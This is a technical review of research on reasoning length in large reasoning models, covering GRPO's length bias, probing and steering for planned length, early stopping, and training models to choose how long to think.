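Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't give the model a length to copy, but the formula for the updates can still favor certain lengths. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, the model writes several responses to each question, and each response gets an advantage, a score that compares its reward with the group's average:

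$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If half of the responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the response, $|o_i|$, so each token is pushed up or down by $A_i/|o_i|$.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. With an advantage of −1, the penalty is 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token response and 0.0001 per token in a 10,000-token response. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones, which receive stronger reinforcement per token.

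Suppose a model has made a mistake that it will almost certainly not recover from. It can give a wrong answer soon, or write much more first. Training would penalize both options equally without the division by length, but with it, stopping soon gets the larger penalty. The model therefore learns to keep writing even though the extra text is very unlikely to earn a reward.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that this pressure is greater on hard training problems, where more of the responses are wrong. The bias could therefore link length to difficulty even if the model never estimates what further reasoning would gain. But if every response to a question is wrong, each reward equals the group's average, so the advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

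Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the updates from right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias matters little there, but it is more serious in a related method, GSPO. However, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a similar training method produced longer outputs when it used wrong responses as well as right ones.

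### Training without the length bias

Liu and colleagues corrected the formula by dividing every response by the same constant instead of by its own length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They call the corrected method Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

Researchers compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics with each method. At first, response length rose along with reward under both. Under GRPO, length kept rising after reward had begun to level off, while under Dr. GRPO its growth slowed. On five test sets, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

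Much of the later growth in length was therefore a side effect of the formula. Neither an attention limit nor a depth limit explains it, because the network was the same and the extra text brought no clear gain in accuracy. But the early growth also occurred with the corrected formula. Longer responses may have earned more reward at that stage, much as reward training moved Wu and colleagues' addition model toward its most accurate length.

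DeepSeek-R1-Zero offers less support for the length bias than one might expect. The bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, but both became about eight times as long. Liu and colleagues report that between the base model and R1-Zero, the average correct answer to MATH questions grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206.

This comparison isn't conclusive. R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model could not, so its wrong answers come from a harder set. The averages also leave out responses that were cut off at the length limit. Still, bias alone can't easily explain why correct answers became so much longer.

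*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and argues that long outputs in general are a side effect of minimizing the training loss, not a deliberate strategy. Its analysis covers PPO, the method from which GRPO derives. The original PPO doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source versions they examined. Developers may therefore have trained many models with this bias unintentionally.

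### Rewards that lengthen or shorten the text

The reward can also push length in either direction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the responses of a model trained with ordinary GRPO shrank to almost nothing. Short answers evidently earned enough reward on these audio questions. When the reward also covered reasoning quality but had no length penalty, responses grew without limit and became unstable. Adding a length penalty kept them stable.

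Reasoning length collapsed under ordinary GRPO, so the GRPO formula doesn't always lengthen reasoning. The collapse also fits the allocation account in one respect, since training removed text that the reward didn't require. The runaway growth is harder to reconcile with good allocation, because the extra text didn't bring a matching gain in correct answers.

A reward can also affect the length of right and wrong answers differently. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose reward penalized length only in correct responses. Correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the maximum. This was a single training run, and wrong answers also come more often from hard questions, which may explain some of the difference in length.

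*ShorterBetter* (2025) removes that last difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, so differences between questions can't explain the gap it found. It sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. The extra length could come from a habit of continuing after a mistake, copied from R1, or from attempts to recover that sometimes succeed.

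### From maze models to large reasoning models

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length generally depends on how far a problem is from the training data, and warn against treating long text from models such as R1 as a sign of effort. Their experiment supports the warning better than the general conclusion. The maze models were trained to imitate a fixed algorithm, with no reward for shorter reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that learned imitation can produce long reasoning, but not that it explains the length in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

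Valmeekam and colleagues then trained some of their maze models with GRPO, rewarding only the final path. For the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid A* search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reward training thus improved the answers while the text followed A* less closely. The researchers don't report whether the link between the text's length and the amount of work became stronger or weaker.

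*m2sv* (2026), a study of larger models, found both fixed and variable reasoning lengths on the same task. It tests whether models can match a street-level view to a map, and groups the questions by how long people took to answer them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more at each harder level, and the 235-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3-VL mostly did too. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, wrote about the same amount at every level, with or without reinforcement learning afterward, though their accuracy improved.

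The constant length seems to come from the fine-tuning examples, as in the mazes. Gemini's longer answers on harder questions could reflect an estimate of the benefit of reasoning longer, but they could also come from training on a wider range of examples.

Training may also affect what an unusually long response indicates. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. In DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from it, accuracy fell as responses got longer, and exceptionally long ones were a sign of failure. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth of responses were still 84.4% correct, only a few points below that model's best group. Researchers therefore can't use the same length threshold to detect failure in every model. Because the groups mix easy and hard questions, these results don't show how additional text affects a particular answer.

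## Is the length planned before the reasoning starts?

A habit learned in training need not involve any judgement about the problem at hand. Allocating effort in advance, however, requires some estimate of how much work lies ahead, formed after the network processes the question and before it writes the first reasoning token. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each position, and have reached opposite conclusions.

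### Probing and steering

Dai and Fan used a linear probe to look for a model's internal count. The same tool can predict reasoning length from *h*, the activation vector at the end of the question:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers fit *w* and *b* to the lengths on one set of questions, then test the predictions on another. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information related to length, but the network may not use it.

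Activation steering tests whether changing a model's activations along a direction *v* affects the length of its output. Researchers replace the activation *h* with *h* + λ*v* while the model is writing, then check whether the text gets longer for positive λ and shorter for negative λ.

### The evidence for a plan

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, probed QwQ-32B and five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning: four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They predicted the number of reasoning tokens from activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it. On MATH questions the probe had not seen, predicted and actual token counts had a correlation above 0.8. In the paper's main example, the correlation was 0.84, which corresponds to about 70%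 of the variation in length. Later layers gave better predictions than early ones.

They then took the average activation for each of MATH's four harder levels and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model wrote. For steering, Sheng and colleagues used the average of the four. These are some of their results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on a test that asks what a piece of code will output:

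| Model and task | Tokens at λ = −0.2 / 0 / +0.2 | Accuracy at λ = −0.2 / 0 / +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 6,490 / 8,088 / 9,863 | 48% / 61% / 56% |
| Qwen 32B, GPQA | 266 / 5,881 / 7,274 | 17% / 56% / 54% |
| Qwen 14B, GPQA | 886 / 6,366 / 5,137 | 15% / 51% / 50% |
| Qwen 1.5B, code output | 1,972 / 4,682 / 10,482 | 26% / 9% / 1% |

Steering usually changed length in the intended direction, though on GPQA the 14-billion-parameter model wrote less under both positive and negative steering. Smaller positive values of λ sometimes raised accuracy, by up to 5.8 percentage points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The strongest negative steering probably did more than shorten the reasoning, because two of the models scored well below the 25% or so expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions.

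Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan their reasoning length in advance. They added the steering vector at every position, including throughout the reasoning, so their steering results are weak evidence that the length is set beforehand. A test of advance planning would change only the activations at the question.

### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can predict reasoning length without detecting a plan. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on an average algebra question and 6,000 on an average geometry question, with a standard deviation of 1,000 within each topic. If the two topics are equally common, predictions based only on the topic will have a correlation of 0.89 with actual length. Question length can also predict reasoning length, since long questions often take more steps. Sheng and colleagues don't compare their probe with a predictor that uses only topic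 and question length.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting output length from a model's activations with predicting it from the question's length and vocabulary, in ordinary chat models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, always guessing the median length for Llama-3.1-8B gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A predictor that used the question's length and vocabulary reduced the error to 50.5, and a probe of the activations reduced it to 42.3. The question's length and vocabulary were therefore enough to achieve about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

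Merzouk and colleagues also had the model answer each question ten times. The answers varied in length by about 35 tokens on average, which sets a floor on the error of any prediction made from the question alone. The probe closed roughly 70% of the gap between the median guess's error and that floor. As another control, they shuffled the training lengths for a probe that predicts remaining length from every position, and it then did little better than the median guess.

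Transfer to other tasks is a harder test, because a probe that relies on the topics of one dataset should fail on another. Probes trained on natural-language questions beat the median guess in 29 of 44 transfers to a different dataset, compared with only 2 of 28 for probes trained on artificial counting tasks. There seems to be a partly general signal of length, at least for answers up to 1,024 tokens, the maximum in this study.

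Even a general signal need not be a target that the network works toward. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) describes reasoning length as the time until the model first produces its end-of-reasoning marker. If the chance of producing it is 1 in 1,000 at every token, the reasoning will average 1,000 tokens, and a lower chance will make the average longer. A network could recognise a type of question and keep this chance low throughout, which would make its average length predictable even if it didn't represent any number of tokens. It would then be following a fixed policy from training, without estimating what further reasoning would gain.

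Models can follow an explicit length target in the prompt. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model asked for a sentence of a given length almost always matched targets below 11 words exactly. This result doesn't show whether a model sets such a target for itself over thousands of tokens.

### Parity, Subsum and Cycle

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested a wider range of tasks and found little sign of a plan. The 12 tasks ranged from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, so that its reasoning would be short and regular. Their predictor had a small nonlinear layer, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe.

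On most tasks, predictions of total length from the first positions of the reasoning had unstable and often low correlations with the actual length. Two tasks stood out in the model trained for them:

- Parity here concerns how often a chosen digit occurs. The model goes through the digits in order.
- Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum that a subsequence of a list can have. The model can find it by working through the list once.

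In both tasks, reasoning length is roughly proportional to input length, so a probe that uses only input length will predict it well. The Cycle task, a form of graph reachability, removes this shortcut. Its connections form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and reasoning length depends on the distance between the two given points. The predictions were unreliable on this task.

This comparison shows that success on Parity and Subsum is poor evidence that the models plan their reasoning length, though it doesn't rule out planning. On Parity, a model that plans would correctly estimate the work from the length of the input. But a model that processes the digits one at a time and stops when they run out would produce the same lengths without estimating anything.

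The failure on Cycle is also ambiguous, because finding the distance between two points takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. If a single pass through the network is too shallow to follow the path, it is also too shallow to measure it, which limits how well the network can estimate the reasoning length before it starts writing.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the final answer. On Parity, prediction accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. They take this as further evidence of short-sighted planning, but it has little bearing on length, because one can estimate how long a count will take without knowing whether the total will be odd.

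### Whether the studies conflict

| | Sheng and colleagues | Merzouk and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Reasoning models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Mainly chat models, 7 to 8 billion | Qwen3-32B and a task-trained 7-billion model |
| Tasks for predicting length | MATH | Seven datasets, two of them artificial | Twelve tasks |
| Length of text | About 3,000 to 4,300 tokens on average on MATH-500 | Up to 1,024 tokens | Over 7,000 tokens on average for Qwen3-32B |
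| Check on shortcuts | None for question length or topic | Surface features, repeated answers, shuffled lengths, transfer | Comparison of Cycle with Parity and Subsum |
| Prediction from the start | Correlation above 0.8 | Error 12% to 43% below the median guess on natural-language tasks | Often low correlation, except on Parity and Subsum |

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. MATH covers several subjects and five levels of difficulty, so its reasoning lengths vary widely, and a rough estimate of a problem's topic and difficulty can predict much of that variation. The same kind of estimate would correlate much less with length within a more uniform task. The modest gains that Merzouk and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation.

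Some disagreement remains over MATH, which Xu and colleagues included among their tasks and do not list as an exception. However, they used different models and converted the questions to multiple choice, which can change how long a model reasons. Running both predictors on the same models and the original questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

To rule out the shortcuts, a study would need questions that match in length and topic but differ in the work required. Cycle puzzles can provide these, because the same list of connections can be paired with a question about points 3 steps apart or 20 steps apart. A probe that passed this test and also worked on topics outside its training set would be detecting something closer to required effort. It should also beat a predictor based on surface features, and the study should compare the probe's error with the variation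 among repeated answers, as Merzouk and colleagues did.

### How much depends on the first word

If the question fixed the length of the reasoning, a small change to its opening words should make little difference. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested this on three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, all of which Sheng and colleagues had also probed. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be much longer than reasoning that begins with "To" or "First". The researchers replaced only the first word of existing traces, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue.

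On school mathematics, replacing an opening typical of long reasoning with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. Replacing an opening typical of short reasoning with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 48 tokens to 510. On coding problems, the reductions were much smaller, at 5% to 13%.

The first word kept its influence through attention. Liu and colleagues blocked attention to it at the small share of later positions where it most affected the next token. This shrank the gap in length between reasoning that started with "First" and reasoning that started with "Okay" by 51% to 96%.

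The activations at the question therefore cannot determine the length on their own. They may influence it, partly by making some openings more likely than others, and the high correlation that Sheng and colleagues found is possible if similar questions usually get similar openings. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn in training which expressions go with long texts. All three models learned from R1, so the effect may be specific to R1's style. It still fits the training-habit account well, whereas an estimate of the value of further reasoning should hardly depend on whether the text began with "Okay".

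### Stopping without a plan

A model could allocate its effort well without planning the length of its reasoning if it stopped once its answer was settled, just as a person looking for lost keys stops on finding them. To do this, the model would need a signal during the run that more reasoning would gain little.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a probe can predict whether an intermediate answer is correct before the model has finished writing it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that the correctness of the final answer could be predicted well above chance early in the reasoning, and generally more accurately later on. Merzouk and colleagues found that their probe's estimate of the remaining length jumped by about 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", though the probe may simply have learned to react to that word.

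Another approach is to interrupt the reasoning at intervals and ask for an answer. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measures how much of the chain of thought a model needs before its answer stops changing. The share was typically near zero for factual questions, about 80% for school and competition mathematics, and near 90% for GPQA and AIME. On this measure, fairly little of the reasoning on hard problems is unnecessary.

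*DyCon* (2026) gives a less favorable picture. It locates the first step at which the correct answer appears, and the median was 33% of the way through the text for QwQ-32B and 43% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But this first appearance may be a guess that the model goes on to doubt, since only the researchers know it is right. The text that follows is wasted only if checking the answer was not worth the extra computation.

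Models seem slow to stop reasoning. In *SyncThink* (2026), the token that ends the reasoning ranked around 1,000th among possible next tokens for a long stretch, even though stopping during that stretch would barely have lowered accuracy. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that an external rule that stops the reasoning once the model's next answer is certain enough cuts token use by 15% to 30% on school mathematics and lowers accuracy by about 0.4 points.

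A model that is slow to stop could still be allocating effort deliberately. Suppose its current answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and further checking would correct half of those errors. Checking would then raise accuracy by five percentage points. If training didn't penalize extra tokens, continuing would be worthwhile however much text the checking took.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models have information about when to stop reasoning but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their search method kept the four candidate texts to which the model gave the highest average probability, and stopped as soon as the end marker was among the eight most likely next tokens for any candidate. On 100 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with 2,213 reasoning tokens using this method, compared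 with 84% and 3,126 tokens under random sampling.

This shows that the model can produce shorter and better reasoning. It is weaker evidence about stopping, because the search chooses a different text instead of ending the same text earlier. A clearer line of reasoning may finish sooner because it contains fewer wrong turns.

A stable answer can also be misleading. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answered 0 at 27 interruptions in a row, through token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace, and settled on −24/25 only near the end. In another case, the model kept answering "D" to a question that had no lettered options. The model was still reasoning and gave a placeholder because it was made to answer. Some of the early convergence in other studies may have the same cause.

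*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which compares ten stopping methods on five models, reports that further reasoning sometimes turned correct intermediate answers into wrong ones, more often than random variation would explain. Forcing a stop did not always work, because some models kept reasoning in the final answer. Token counts that leave out the answer can thus overstate how many tokens early stopping saves. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) attributes this continued reasoning partly to attention, since increasing attention to the inserted end marker made models less likely to continue.

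### What steering can and cannot show

Steering gives stronger evidence than probing that a direction affects length, but researchers can find such directions in several ways. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) contrasts fast and slow styles of reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) compares activations just before the reasoning ends with activations just before another step, which yields a direction for stopping and involves no forecast of total length. Adding Sheng and colleagues' vector lowers the score of the end marker, so this vector may also act on the decision to stop.

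They argue that this lower score results from planning rather than causing the longer reasoning, because changing the score directly worked badly. When they doubled it in the 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning fell from about 3,400 tokens to 1,000, but the final answer grew from under 400 tokens to 5,800 and accuracy dropped from 92% to 56%. The test shows that their vector does more than change this score. The vector also makes words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" more likely, which could lengthen the text without any plan.

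A large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a network, so a steering experiment needs to compare its chosen direction with others. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes this comparison for answers. Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's answer much more often than steering at right angles to it. Merzouk and colleagues used steering to move Llama's average response length from 227 tokens to as low as 155 and as high as 283, but they acknowledge that they did not test random directions for comparison. They also caution that their result does not show that the model uses the signal when it is not being steered.

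Changing a model's activation along some direction can change how long it reasons without showing what that direction represents. It could be an estimate of whether more reasoning is worth the tokens, a habit tied to certain topics, or a general tendency to continue. Evidence for the allocation account would need to show that activation along the direction changes when the token price or the expected gain changes and the problem stays the same. It would also need to show that blocking this change stops the model from adjusting its reasoning length.

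## Models trained to choose how long to reason

Steering changes reasoning length from outside the model. Researchers can also train a model to state how long it will reason, then change the penalty per token and test whether the model chooses a different length.

### Choosing a mode with the first token

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) used problems from MATH to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with one of three words: "NoThink" for answering as quickly as possible, "Short" for brief reasoning or "Long" for extended reasoning. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

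A wrong answer earns nothing, and a response without a mode word earns −0.5. A correct answer that takes *L* tokens after the mode word earns $1.3 \times 0.99984^L$ in NoThink mode, $1.2 \times 0.99994^L$ in Short mode and 1 in Long mode:

| Tokens | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

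NoThink therefore gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from 800 to 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, an answer also counts as wrong if it comes after 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode. Without these caps, the model could write "Short" and then reason at length.

Such a choice easily collapses to a single mode. If one mode earns slightly more, the model picks it more often, training reinforces it more often, and the other modes disappear. Once every response to a question uses the same mode, GRPO has nothing to compare it with. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented this in two ways. For the first 45 of 90 training steps, they forced two of the eight responses to each question into each mode and left the other two free. They also added a correction to each free response's advantage:

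$$\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - f\right)$$

Here *f* is the share of free responses that chose the same mode, and β sets the strength of the correction. The correction raises the advantage of correct responses in rare modes and lowers the advantage of wrong responses in overused modes, so it never rewards a wrong response. By the end of training, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%.

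An earlier version with two modes used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and collapsed to one mode within 50 training steps. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and extra tokens did not make failed attempts succeed, so varying the length by problem had no benefit.

### Savings and losses in accuracy

On MATH-500, average output length fell 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The network's layers and heads stayed the same, so limits on attention bandwidth or depth were not why the model had written most of the text it later cut.

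On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model used 76% fewer tokens without further training, but its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it used only 13% fewer tokens and its average accuracy hardly changed.

Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used the same mode:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
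|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoThink only | 66.8% | 1,096 | 75.7% | 336 |
| Short only | 72.7% | 2,030 | 75.6% | 440 |
| Long only | 80.2% | 4,507 | 83.7% | 1,665 |
| Free choice | 78.2% | 2,811 | 78.1% | 459 |

### Does the model sort problems by difficulty?

Each MATH-500 problem has one of five difficulty labels, which the model never saw in training. The model chose NoThink less often and Long more often at each higher level, which is good evidence that its choice follows difficulty.

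As further evidence, Kassenaar and colleagues report that NoThink and Short responses became more accurate than Long ones. Sorting problems by difficulty would produce this result, but it doesn't mean that brief reasoning works better. Suppose brief reasoning solves 95% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while long reasoning solves 97% and 60%. If the model answers every easy problem briefly and every hard one at length, its brief answers are 95% correct and its long ones 60%, even though long reasoning is better on both kinds. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that skips reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions, and the same caution applies.

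Forcing the mode removes this effect. While Kassenaar and colleagues were still forcing some responses, Long was the most accurate mode and NoThink the least. The order reversed around step 50, soon after the forcing ended. Among the models trained on a single mode, those using long reasoning also did best. Kassenaar and colleagues did not force modes on the finished model, which would be the most direct test.

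The single-mode models allow an indirect comparison between the model's choice of mode and random assignment. Assigning MATH-500 problems at random to the Short-only or Long-only model, in proportions that gave an average of 2,811 tokens, would yield about 75% accuracy. The model that chose its own mode reached 78%, about three points higher. On GSM8K, its advantage over a random mix of the NoThink-only and Long-only models was just under two points, and on AIME it was negligible.

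Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, forced both modes on the same problems. A model with 7 billion parameters, also trained on R1's traces, answered each MATH-500 problem 16 times with reasoning and 16 times without. Accuracy was about the same on the three easier levels, and skipping the reasoning was slightly better on the easiest. Across three sets of problems, reasoning raised accuracy by these amounts:

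| Problems | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain | Extra tokens | Gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1% | 87.9% | 2.8 pp | 399 | 7.0 pp |
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | 90.2% | 9.6 pp | 2,977 | 3.2 pp |
| AIME 2024 | 24.2% | 53.5% | 29.3 pp | 8,377 | 3.5 pp |

Two other studies suggest the same. In *PATS* (2025), starting in the most complex of three modes clearly helped on hard tasks, but on easy tasks starting in the simplest was about as accurate. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), letting a 7-billion-parameter model continue reasoning raised its AIME accuracy from 27.7% to 58.1%.

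### When another step is worth its price

Harder questions do not always gain more from reasoning. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They called a question partly solvable if more than 25% and at most 75% of the responses were correct. On these questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses and was lower for much shorter or longer responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

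Part of this pattern follows from the definition, since a question with 98% or 2% correct responses leaves little room for length to matter. The comparison also covers only the lengths the models happened to write, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model reasoned for much longer than usual on a hard question. Subtracting the counts that He and colleagues give for the other groups leaves only 20 to 36 partly solvable questions among the 500 in MATH-500, depending on the model.

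Still, the finding fits the formula for the value of one more unit of computation, under which a model should continue while the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the token price. Suppose three questions have these chances of a correct answer if the model stops after a given number of tokens:

| Tokens written | Easy | Partly solvable | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 30% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 45% | 3% |
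| 2,000 | 98% | 55% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 62% | 4% |

If the penalty for every 1,000 tokens equals three percentage points of accuracy, the model should answer the easy question at once, because the first 1,000 tokens would add only two points. It should also answer the very hard question at once. On the partly solvable question, the first three blocks of 1,000 tokens add 15, 10 and 5 points and the fourth adds only 2, so the model should stop at 3,000 tokens. If the penalty were six points, it should stop at 2,000.

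As in the cup puzzle, the model's choice of length also has to reflect later gains. If accuracy stays at 10% for 4,000 tokens and then jumps to 60% at 5,000, using all 5,000 tokens would subtract 15 points for length and add 50 for accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on a simpler version of the rule. A response that skips the reasoning earns a bonus δ in addition to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training favors skipping if

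$$\bar{R}_{\text{skip}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{reason}}$$

where each $\bar{R}$ is the share of correct answers in that mode. (Skipping must also beat the original model's accuracy, with the same bonus.) With δ = 0.05, the model should reason only if doing so adds at least five percentage points.

This bonus is the same however long the reasoning would be, and making it depend on length can reverse the decision about whether to reason. Going by the averages for the 7-billion-parameter model, a fixed penalty of five points makes reasoning worthwhile on MATH-500 and AIME but not on GSM8K. With a penalty of five points per 1,000 tokens, reasoning would be worthwhile only on GSM8K, where it adds little accuracy but takes very few tokens. Harder problems are therefore not always the ones where reasoning is most worthwhile.

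Zhang and colleagues also varied the bonus for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| δ | MATH-500: skipped / tokens / accuracy | AIME 2024: skipped / tokens / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% / 2,511 / 86.0% | 0.2% / 9,279 / 34.8% |
| 0.05 | 76.8% / 1,782 / 82.0% | 40.4% / 6,679 / 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 90.4% / 1,272 / 78.2% | 83.5% / 5,301 / 26.7% |

This is direct evidence that the penalty for reasoning during training affects how long models reason, since the architecture and the problems were the same. However, each row is a separately trained model, so the results don't show that a single model would reason less if the penalty rose after training.

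The gain from longer reasoning on a particular question may also be hard for a model to estimate. He et al. trained models with a method called CARE, which sorts 16 responses to a question by length, compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves, and rewards shorter or longer responses depending on which half did better. In cases where the 16 responses favored one half, they repeated the comparison with a random eight of them and got the same result only about three-quarters of the time.

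CARE raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on four mathematics tests from 52.7% to 57.4% and reduced its token count from 11,078 to 6,907. But ordinary GRPO, with no reward for length, reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens. Most of the reduction in tokens therefore did not depend on estimating how useful length was for each question.

### Different lengths for the same question

A model's reasoning length can vary widely across repeated attempts at the same question, so the question alone does not determine it. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* compares 20 chains of thought per question from each of four large reasoning models. The shortest chain was 25% to 50% shorter than a random one and usually more accurate. Exceptions include QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where the shortest chains were right 66.7% of the time and random ones 72.3%.

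On the mathematics tests, the longest of 20 chains sampled for a question was on average 1.9 to 3.3 times as long as the shortest, depending on the model. The hardest third of questions took 2.2 to 3 times as many tokens as the easiest third. Comparing the longest and shortest chains exaggerates the typical spread, but chance still makes a large difference to length.

Attempts at the same question have the same difficulty and initial load, so the difference between them must start with the random choice of tokens. The model may then wander. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, wrong chains contained an average of 352 expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", compared with 95 in correct ones. Wrong chains are longer, but they usually contained more of these expressions even when the lengths were similar.

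Some of this variation is useful. A model may gain more from further reasoning when it has run into a contradiction than when it has just confirmed its answer, so a model that followed the value-of-computation rule would also vary the length of its chains. The shortest chain also isn't always the most accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared chains of different lengths for the same AIME problems. For DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, accuracy tended to rise with length at first and then fall.

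### Stated budgets and effort settings

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that DeepSeek-R1 mostly ignored reasoning budgets stated in the prompt. The model was told to reason for about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, but it wrote around 8,000 whatever the budget. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the responses by about 20%, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened them by only 5%. Accuracy was unrelated to the budget, and the model mentioned the budget in only one of its traces.

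R1's training had rewarded correct answers and proper format, but not keeping to a length budget. A second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with an added reward for output within 100 tokens of a target length. The model learned to follow the budget but was less accurate than one trained without the length reward. Rewarding it for staying below a maximum led to very short responses instead. R1's failure to follow budgets therefore doesn't show that transformers can't control their reasoning length. Because the prompt supplied the target length, the experiment also doesn't show whether the smaller model can judge how much reasoning a problem needs.

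Commercial models now come with settings for reasoning length. According to an overview by IntuitionLabs, OpenAI offers effort levels, and Google has replaced the token budgets of Gemini 2.5 with thinking levels in Gemini 3. Anthropic is replacing token budgets with an adaptive effort setting in its newest models. The overview also reports that, as of September 2026, all three charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for visible output.

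A natural way to use these settings is for the user to indicate how much a correct answer is worth, which is rarely clear from the question alone, and for the model to estimate how much further reasoning would help. At $10 per million tokens, the listed price of Claude Sonnet 5, 1,000 reasoning tokens cost one cent. To justify that cost, they must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point if the answer is worth a dollar, or ten points if it is worth ten cents.

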